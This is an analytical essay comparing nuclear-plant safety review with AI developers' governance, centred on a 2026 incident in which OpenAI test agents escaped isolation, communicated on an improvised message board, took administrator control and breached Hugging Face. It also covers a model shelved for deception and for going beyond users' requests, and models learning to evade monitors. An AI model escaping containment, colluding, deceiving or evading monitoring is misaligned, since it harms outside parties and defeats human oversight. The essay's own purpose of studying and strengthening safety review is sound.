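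OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal compliance document from May 2026, has a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, covering risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. But it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older framework, partly because it lacks the duty to stop developing a Critical model. The criticism is fair for internal work, despite the lower threshold for harm.

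The Frontier Governance Framework contains something close to a nuclear safety case's operating limits. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. It also promises to consider every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. OpenAI need not update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exemption could cause problems because planned releases slip, and the old model stays in use during the delay.

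The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based its triggers for review more on the size of a change. It called for a full new assessment after a roughly fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. It also called for one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, which would catch gradual changes that were too small to notice individually. The regular risk reports in the February 2026 version work more like a periodic review than a hold point.

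All of these rules base review on the model, whereas a nuclear licensee bases it on the proposed change. This matters in practice because connecting a model to the internet or switching off a monitor does not alter the model's capabilities. The Frontier Governance Framework partly allows for this by treating riskier uses of a model as a reason to update the model's report. None of the documents appears to have a general rule that an independent reviewer must agree before a particular dangerous test begins.

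### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a check before public release would not have applied to it.

The technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on the same day in August, contain enough dates to reconstruct who decided what.

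| Date | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent (a model working by itself) use an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Carried on training |
| 27 June | A security tool had flagged suspicious activity, and responders had traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
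| 4–5 July | The agents had crashed an internal server, and responders found signs that they had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | Staff had dealt with the weaknesses they had found | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence connecting the tests with the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
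| 21 July | OpenAI's models had been involved | Disclosed the incident publicly |
| August | A forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability | Paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

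*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and changed this to "should have" in the accompanying post. It is still worth separating the decisions that a grading scheme would have sent to a reviewer from those that look wrong only in hindsight.

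**Running the tests.** The table leaves out the first decision, which was to run the tests as OpenAI had designed them. A nuclear licensee would have treated this as an experiment and probably put it in the top grade. The staff were testing whether a model whose limits they did not know could break into computers, and they had switched off some of its usual safeguards. If the isolation failed, people outside the company could be harmed.

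A reviewer would have asked who was monitoring the tests. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it already ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later worked out that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A reviewer needed no hindsight to ask about monitoring, but might have needed it to refuse permission for the tests, because OpenAI had checked the isolated environment and the agents got out through undiscovered flaws.

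The reviewer might also have asked what the models would do when they got stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Nobody could have predicted that figure, but a test designer can foresee that some tasks will prove impossible and give the model a way to stop.

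Grading would probably have missed the signs in May, since nobody was proposing a change. A safety case might have caught them, because it would have included the claim that agents working on separate tasks could neither reach the internet nor talk to each other, and the team saw both parts of that claim fail in late May. On a nuclear site, such an observation should trigger an incident report and a review of the safety case. The team could not fairly have been expected to foresee a break-in, since the seriousness of agents working together became clear only later, but they should have had a rule about whom to inform.

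Hindsight makes the most difference in judging the advice given on 27 June. The on-call staff saw suspicious network activity during a hacking test, which is roughly what such a test produces. They had found an explanation and had no obvious reason to think it incomplete. But they knew that the agents were using a message board that nobody had intended. If the test plan had listed unauthorised communication as a reason to stop, the staff would not have had to judge its importance on the spot.

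The restart on 7 July is the decision that a nuclear operator would most clearly have sent to a reviewer. Agents had taken control of an internal server, staff had modified the system in response, and the company wanted to resume the activity that had caused the problem. On a nuclear site, the internal regulator would normally have to agree before the restart.

Most of the information such a reviewer needed was available at the time. By 5 July responders had evidence of administrator-level control, and the 27 June investigation had already found the message board. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication. An independent reviewer who asked for every earlier alert involving the same server would probably have connected the two findings. She could then have asked why the agents were cooperating and whether the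 repairs would stop them from cooperating in some other way.

She might still have approved the restart, since she could not have known about the remaining flaws either. But she could have required monitoring, or allowed only a small trial for the first few days. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, so a small, monitored trial had a good chance of revealing the problem before it reached another company.

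The urgent route would not have justified skipping this review. Responders were right to take the server offline on 5 July without waiting, because that was a safety emergency. Restarting the tests two days later kept the research on schedule but protected no one, and ONR does not allow the urgent route to be used for that kind of convenience.

**Stopping and disclosing.** Nobody needed a grading scheme to decide to stop the tests or disclose what had happened. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, within hours of the alert. The company connected the tests to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. By then a reviewer could add little. At one stage the agents went from their first foothold on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and most committees could not arrange a meeting that quickly.

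### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The August pause was much more cautious. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

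This resembles staged work at a nuclear site, where a small trial comes before the most important step. Outsiders don't know who agreed to each restart, or whether any of those people had no stake in the result. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after the company had described it as still on hold. The evidence may have been ready by then, but outsiders have no record of a reviewer saying so.

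OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Staff now need a good reason to let an activity continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. This is probably the most valuable of the changes, although the rule applies to alerts from the new monitors, and the June alert came from a different security tool.

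OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has also begun to match safeguards to risk. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of every use of Astra with tools. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), "Those requirements and expectations vary with the level of risk that we see." A nuclear engineer would recognise this principle but would want the levels written down.

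They should eventually appear in the new Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the rewrite because models were reaching or approaching the Critical thresholds, and stressed that it was not simply reacting to the incident. The new version did not seem to be out by early December 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI could argue that the instruction to halt no longer applied because it had specified its safeguards by listing new controls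 in August. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached that level, but was instead improvising safeguards when it needed them. The critics have the stronger argument, because a hold point is much weaker if the people waiting at it write the conditions for passing.

Later announcements point towards a more formal system. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company starts or continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models, which could create hold points partway through training. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training and testing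 into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides its controls into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has gone online. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Monitoring covers most uses of the models and all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

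These controls would have made the events of July much less likely. They also fill part of the gap in the older framework, which concentrated on release. But a fast off switch limits the damage after something has gone wrong, while an independent reviewer might have noticed on 6 July that restarting was a bad idea.

### An invented example: grading six changes

A developer could adopt nuclear grading by keeping the four grades but basing them on severe harm to people, inside or outside the company, instead of on radiation. Grade 1 changes would go to independent assessors and then to the safety committee. Grade 2 changes would go to the assessors and a senior manager.

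Suppose the developer has a model with High hacking ability that a small research team uses in an isolated environment. In one month, its staff propose six changes:

| Proposed change | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to the public | 1 | Millions of people could misuse it, and the developer cannot undo harm that has already happened |
| Start a training run ten times larger than the last | 1 | Nobody knows what the new model will be able to do, and it could become dangerous before anyone tests it |
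| Replace the monitor with a cheaper one that catches less | 1 | Other safety arguments rely on the monitor, and if it fails nobody may notice |
| Let the model read and edit the company's internal code | 2 | It could insert hidden flaws, but staff can check its edits and reverse them |
| Add new safety training | 2 | Bad training could teach the model to hide its behaviour from tests, but the model stays isolated until the next review |
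| Let 20 more employees ask it questions, without giving it tools | 3 | It can only produce text, for a few trained people whose access the developer can withdraw |

Safety training is the change that staff would be most likely to grade too low. Because its purpose is to make the model safer, a manager might reasonably wonder why it needs a review. It needs one for the same reason as the cooling pumps. If developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't catch, and it would then do better in the tests that the developer uses to decide on release. The assessors should therefore see results from tests that were not used in the training.

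Replacing the monitor with a cheaper one could let many more dangerous actions through, even though it looks like a minor technical substitution. Suppose the present monitor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous actions and the cheaper one catches 95. Whoever proposes the change might describe it as a drop of four percentage points, but the number of missed actions would rise from one in 100 to five. Developers have a financial reason to make such a change. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million a year running its models would pay about $20 million more for monitoring, and a monitor at half the price would save it $10 million a year.

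Small details can change the other grades. If the coding tools gave the model internet access, that proposal would rise to grade 1, because a mistake could harm outsiders and staff could not simply reverse it. If the whole company started using the model with tools, the last change would rise to at least grade 2. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability.

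The large training run needs hold points as well as a grade. The committee could approve the first tenth of the run, require tests before the rest, and require another stop before anyone connects the model to tools. For each stop, the plan should name the result that would end the run, because an entry such as "Review progress at 10%" would let the run continue whatever the review found.

Somebody also has to look at the six proposals together. The case for letting the model edit internal code probably depends on the current monitor watching it. If the developer approves the cheaper monitor two weeks later, it changes the basis of the first decision without reopening it. A secretary with a list of which safety cases depend on the monitor could spot this in a few minutes, and the coding proposal would go back to its assessors before the new monitor went into use.

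## What happens when reviewers or staff object

Sending a proposal to the right reviewers achieves little if managers can quietly ignore their advice. A UK licensee may reject its nuclear safety committee's advice, but it must give its reasons in writing, and ONR can read them.

### How a licensee rejects advice

Suppose the committee discusses the new cooling pumps on 1 March and advises another month of tests on the electronic controls. Licence condition 13 gives the licensee 14 days to send ONR "a full and accurate record" of everything the members discussed, including their advice. ONR therefore has the minutes by 15 March and can also demand the papers the members considered.

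If managers intend to reject all or part of the advice, they must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. The duty begins when they form that intention, so ONR should normally hear before the pumps are installed. Managers who agreed to two weeks of tests instead of four would have to justify dropping the other two.

ONR's March 2026 guidance adds some duties inside the company. If the board or senior managers reject the committee's advice at a meeting, they must record their reasons in the minutes of that meeting. The licensee shares the reasons with the committee's chair, who informs the members. The licensee also summarises the committee's advice and its own responses in the annual review of the site, which makes it harder for managers to accept advice and then forget it.

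The guidance defines advice as anything that could significantly affect nuclear safety, immediately or later, if the licensee failed to act on it. It also includes anything that could lead the licensee to break a licence condition. The extra month of tests counts as advice because badly tested controls might fail when the reactor needs cooling. Much of what members say at a meeting doesn't meet this definition, such as a suggestion to reorganise the appendices of the safety case. The minutes should include these lesser points, but managers can reject them without notifying ONR.

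This threshold means that ONR isn't notified of every small disagreement. It also lets managers avoid notifying ONR by persuading the chair to describe awkward advice as a point for consideration. ONR has a fair chance of noticing this, because the minutes have to cover the whole discussion and, under the guidance, the chair should have disagreements formally recorded. A company that copied the definition but showed outsiders only the official advice would lose this protection.

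An AI developer would also need a shorter deadline for the minutes. Fourteen days is reasonable for pumps that will run for decades, but a developer could release a model three days after its last review. Whoever is overseeing the decision should receive the minutes, or at least a list of the advice, before the release.

### Letters of concern

A committee meets only occasionally, while the internal regulator's staff are on site every week and find problems that nobody has put on an agenda. Their main tool is the letter of concern. ONR suggests that licensees require managers to respond formally to these letters, particularly when they decide to do nothing, in which case the response should record their reasons.

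For instance, an inspector might find a crew maintaining new pumps from drawings of an earlier version. She writes to the maintenance manager, who can replace the drawings or reply that only the labels have changed. The company then has a dated record of what she found, what the manager decided and why, so he cannot claim that nobody told him if a pump later fails because of a wrongly connected cable.

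The letter doesn't stop the work, but ONR expects the internal regulator to be able to advise managers to halt an activity, and to take the matter to the top of the company if they refuse. It also wants the board to see the actions that come out of independent challenge and follow them until they are complete, so a manager who disagrees with a letter can't simply wait for it to be forgotten.

ONR says only that licensees "should consider" the formal reply process, and no licence condition mentions these letters. An AI developer could still easily copy the letters, because they require neither a regulator nor any new power. When an OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board two months before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had to write down why training could safely continue. A formal letter would have required a reply, and the staff who investigated the next alert in June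 could have read the letter and the reply.

A developer that adopted the practice should set a deadline for replies, perhaps five working days, and automatically send unanswered letters to the board's safety committee. Otherwise a busy manager could reject a concern without giving reasons, just by not replying.

### How OpenAI's committee has used its powers

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. His testimony is still the best evidence about the committee. Not For Private Gain counted it as evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise to let the committee require safeguards and halt releases.

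The testimony shows that the SSC does more than listen to briefings, but it's unclear how much power the committee has. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, which met no pushback, so we don't know what would happen if the chief executive refused one. OpenAI's leaders may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they didn't mind. It would help a lot to know how long each delay was, because waiting three days for a late test result is very different from holding back a finished model for two months.

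The critics asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing how any model works.

A committee also can't use its powers on a proposal that nobody sends it. In a video deposition for the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not been telling the truth when he told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

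This is one witness's account of a private conversation. It concerns an internal board that reviewed new models, so it is not evidence about how OpenAI treats the SSC today. Still, it suggests a simple precaution. Anyone who says a model is exempt from review should have to show the exemption in writing, signed by the person who granted it, and send a copy to the reviewers who would otherwise have seen the model.

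### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

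OpenAI does not appear to have named the person or body that made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports only that the company chose not to release the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated was responsible for the decision, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SSC could also have insisted on withholding the model. Jain explained the decision to reporters, but that doesn't show she made it.

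A designer who wanted to copy what worked would need to know who decided, because very different events could have led to the same announcement. Perhaps the SAG advised against the release and Altman agreed within the hour, which would show that OpenAI's leaders listen to advice. Or perhaps Altman wanted to go ahead and the SSC stopped him, which would show that the committee can overrule them.

Outside experts noticed the gap too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also supported it, and noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing that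 likelihood, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the right threshold.

Jackson (2026) went further in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, which gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral decision" but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Nuclear practice supports part of this argument. A licensee decides whether its own plant is safe enough to run, so an AI company under a similar system would still have to make the judgement that OpenAI made. But for the most hazardous activities, the licensee also needs ONR's permission, and ONR would know whether the licensee's own reviewers had objected.

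Anthropic seems to have no comparable public record. Nobody has testified that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board's safety and risk committee delayed a model, as Kolter did about the SSC. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company's leaders made that choice more than a year before the Trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) existed, so it is little evidence of whether either can restrain them now.

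The silence is hard to interpret. The RSO may have sent several models back for more work without Anthropic announcing it, or may never have disagreed with the chief executive. Anthropic could publish each year how many times the RSO, the Trust or the board's committee asked for a change or a delay, and how the company responded. Even a count of zero would be useful if outsiders could compare it with the number of releases.

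### Reported advice or a private veto

Nuclear licensees and OpenAI give their committees influence in nearly opposite ways. A nuclear safety committee can't stop anything, but the regulator, ONR, learns when managers reject the committee's advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, though its discussions are private.

An advisory committee can object early and often because its objections don't automatically delay a launch. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million, and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model had a hidden flaw. Waiting is worthwhile on average if the chance of such a flaw is above 5%, so a committee member who is 90% sure that the model is fine should vote to wait. Many people would find that vote hard to cast among colleagues who are ready to launch, and harder the third time. It is easier to agree on a paragraph of advice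 that managers have to answer.

The advisory arrangement also keeps responsibility clear, because whoever rejects the committee's advice has to record the reasons. Over several years, the regulator can see patterns in a company's decisions that no single decision would reveal. An inspector would worry about a company that rejected advice six times in a year to protect its schedule, even though any one rejection may be sensible.

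But all of this depends on the regulator. ONR employs people who understand reactors, and it can refuse permission. If rejected advice went to an agency that had no specialists, or that could only state its disapproval, managers would soon learn that they could reject advice without consequences.

The veto's great advantage for AI developers today is that it doesn't depend on a competent regulator. It can also work quickly. If testers find a serious problem the night before a launch, the SSC can stop the release without first getting a government office to review the results. Because the process is private, staff can describe an unrepaired security flaw frankly, and managers can admit doubts without worrying that a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer will read them.

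A veto can be effective even when nobody uses it, because a manager who expects the SSC to refuse a model with weak safeguards has good reason to strengthen them first. This makes a private veto almost impossible to judge from outside, since a record of no vetoes could mean either that everybody respects the committee or that it never dares to object.

For an AI developer without an equivalent of ONR, the veto is the better choice, but it does not require complete secrecy. Nuclear safety committees' minutes go to ONR, but condition 13 does not require the licensee to publish them, so at least one outsider can see the disagreements while commercial secrets stay protected.

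OpenAI could do something similar by sending the SSC's minutes in confidence to the attorneys general, whose offices already meet regularly with its leaders. It could then publish a short annual summary listing the number of models reviewed, the delays requested, the length of each delay and any request the company resisted. Members might speak a little less freely if they knew a government lawyer would read the minutes. ONR has accepted that drawback for its own committees, and the SSC's decisions could affect far more people than most decisions about cooling pumps.

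### When OpenAI's leaders reject the SAG's advice

The SAG is purely advisory, so a way to make rejected advice visible matters more for it than for the SSC. If the SAG recommended two more weeks of tests because a new model sometimes hides its reasoning, and the chief executive decided to release the model on schedule, OpenAI's published rules would not require the company to tell anyone outside.

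An OpenAI employee who asked for a summary of the SAG's reasoning could compare it with the release date. The Preparedness Framework also lets the SSC see the process, review decisions and ask leaders for reports. But it doesn't require leaders to notify the SSC whenever they reject a recommendation. The SSC may well hear about a rejection in an ordinary briefing, but that briefing would come from the company's leaders, one of whom had rejected the advice.

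A short notice would solve most of this problem. It should quote the SAG's recommendation in full, since a summary by the person who disagreed with it might make it sound weaker. It should also give the reasons for rejecting it and the planned release date. The SAG's members should get a copy so they can correct any mistakes. The release would wait until the SSC's chair had confirmed reading the notice and decided whether the committee needed to meet. This rule would be almost no burden if OpenAI's leaders rarely reject the SAG's advice, and the SSC needs to know if they often do.

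### What ONR means by a challenge culture

Notices and letters only help if people are willing to write unwelcome things in them. ONR therefore expects licensees to have a "challenge culture", in which everybody gives and receives advice and challenge as a normal part of their work. That includes an apprentice who thinks a valve looks wrong and a director who is told about it on the last day of an outage.

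ONR thinks this culture has to start with directors and senior managers, and that procedures alone can't create it. Inspectors look for a board chair who encourages challenge among the directors, and a safety director who challenges the board effectively. Board members, especially those from outside the company, should be able to commission independent advice. Inspectors also look for managers who ask for bad news as well as good, and who support and recognise employees who challenge them.

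Some of these features are easy to check, such as whether the board has ever paid for independent advice. Others are so vague that a company could satisfy them with superficial measures such as posters. Someone designing safety review at an AI developer might learn more by asking staff about the last time somebody held up a project over a safety concern, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody can think of an example, either the company has had no serious safety problems or people have learned to keep quiet about them.

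Colleagues draw their own conclusions from how a company treats people who challenge it. One dismissal that looks like punishment will probably influence them more than repeated announcements of an open-door policy. It can have that effect even if the company had a good reason that it can't explain publicly.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI faced this problem in October 2026, when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three posted a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, and the company replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

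OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, noted that the company was not more specific, but said its work requires "a high degree of trust".

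The researchers gave a separate explanation for each person:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter maintains that he tried to follow the company's policies as they then stood.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot trouble in it. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to the letter.
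- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information for a news article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but said nobody had asked them about it. Balesni went further, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

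OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders choose between these accounts. It has some legitimate reasons not to, since a full explanation might reveal confidential information or unfairly damage the three researchers' reputations. AI developers also need strict rules on secrets. An employee who carelessly shared details of an unrepaired security flaw could cause serious harm, even with good intentions, and a company cannot give outside evaluators broad access if it doesn't trust its own staff with information.

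The researchers' letter gives OpenAI some support on the question of free speech. In it, they praise the company's earlier openness and mention that 394 employees signed a petition about pacing AI development. If OpenAI fired people simply for disagreeing in public, it could have fired many others. But the researchers' account is detailed, and parts of it should be easy to check. For example, Wang's requests to the IT department presumably left a written record.

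OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the rules were still changing during an unprecedented investigation. Someone with dated copies of the policies and Korbak's messages could probably settle much of that question quickly. OpenAI does not appear to have said who conducted its investigation, or whether anyone independent of management checked the result.

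The SSC could do that checking without publishing anything. Dismissals of safety staff concern the committee because it depends on them to tell it what is wrong with a model. If they become afraid to talk, the SSC will get worse information and may not realise it. Other dismissals are usually a matter for managers, and the committee shouldn't hear every employment dispute. A sensible rule would require an independent director to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone whose job includes challenging its safety decisions, except in an emergency, when the company could suspend the person's access first.

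The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and another OpenAI body, the Mission Advisory Council, and made three recommendations. The first was to keep the promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. The second was to preserve people's ability to monitor the most advanced models. The researchers argued that as long as safety depends on monitoring, OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further. The third was to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with external safety organisations. The researchers also asked for the letter to circulate widely among employees.

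In effect, the three had written the SSC a letter of concern. They did not ask for their jobs back, and two of their recommendations were about future safety work that the committee oversees. At a nuclear licensee that followed ONR's suggestion, managers would have had to answer an internal regulator's letter formally and give reasons for anything they declined to do. The SSC has no such duty towards former employees, and it does not seem to have answered in public. A reply to each recommendation would help current staff more than a general assurance that OpenAI welcomes debate.

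### What protection staff have

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the Act. It also bars company rules and contracts that would prevent such reports. Anthropic has its own reporting channel under the RSP. The table describes the May 2025 version, which the company has since rewritten.

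| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's RSP (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Any possible breach of the policy |
| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate | The RSO, or a board member if the report concerns the RSO |
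| Anonymous reports | Large developers must provide an internal channel | Yes |
| What happens next | The employee gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get reports at least quarterly | The company investigates, and the RSO tells the board about serious cases and trends |
| Who enforces the protection | The courts | Anthropic |

SB 53 gives an employee who sues a considerable advantage. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer could meet this standard if it had kept good records of an investigation, but would struggle if it had produced its reasons only after the dismissal.

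The law's biggest limitation is its narrow coverage. An engineer who sees a dangerous test result but has no responsibility for safety risks may not qualify for its protection. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports what she reasonably believes is illegal conduct, but an AI developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 also limits catastrophic risks to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a worrying trend in test results might not amount to a specific and substantial danger of that kind.

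SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably worked in covered roles, but the law would not clearly protect Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's with other companies. Korbak and Balesni would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning their own managers about a serious danger, but they have not alleged this in anything they have published.

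The law also does little about rejected advice. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks it makes them publish, so an employee can report a breach to the attorney general. But the document OpenAI uses to comply leaves out the SAG's main duties. An employee who reported only that the chief executive had ignored the SAG's recommendation might therefore not be reporting a breach.

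Anthropic's channel covers more people and smaller problems, which makes it more useful for everyday mistakes. The 2025 policy also promised to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise covers public statements, whereas SB 53's list includes neither journalists nor the general public. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher went public in September 2026 with his concerns about AI escaping human control, and that US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules.

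However, the company wrote the policy, investigates the reports and can change the rules. An employee who did not trust it to handle her report fairly would be safer using SB 53, if her job and her concern qualified. A developer could close most of the gap by extending the Act's protections to all its staff by contract and adding its board's safety committee and approved outside evaluators to the list of people they may tell.

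## Where the nuclear model does not fit AI developers

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI developers should work as carefully as nuclear plant operators.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the longest extracts from the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, fixing its safeguards when it found problems. He thought this approach guaranteed periodic failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and that they would grow as the systems became more capable. He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft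 or reactors safe.

The published extracts are more about staffing and culture than new law, despite the headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. But Robinson also thought stronger incentives had to come from outside the company, because he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. If he is right, even a well-designed internal committee at OpenAI won't be enough.

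OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its security and working more with outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. This is a fair answer to a charge of recklessness, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the company lacks people who have done this kind of work elsewhere.

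### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected very powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

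A test of 500 requests would almost certainly miss a flaw that produces one harmful answer in 100,000, but if 10,000 people each make ten requests a day, the flaw will appear about once a day. A company that releases a chatbot to those 10,000 people first and monitors it closely can fix the flaw before millions of people use it. Users also do things that no planner would have thought of.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a company relying on this method will inevitably respond too late. Whether it does depends on how serious the first failure is. A company can learn from a rude answer or bad medical advice, but it might not get a second chance after its model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI accepts that some models may become too risky for an ordinary release, and suggests limiting them to trusted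 users or controlled settings.

Iterative deployment, the usual defence of the practice Robinson criticised, is also an argument about releases. His best example, the attack on Hugging Face, came out of an internal test, so that defence does not cover it.

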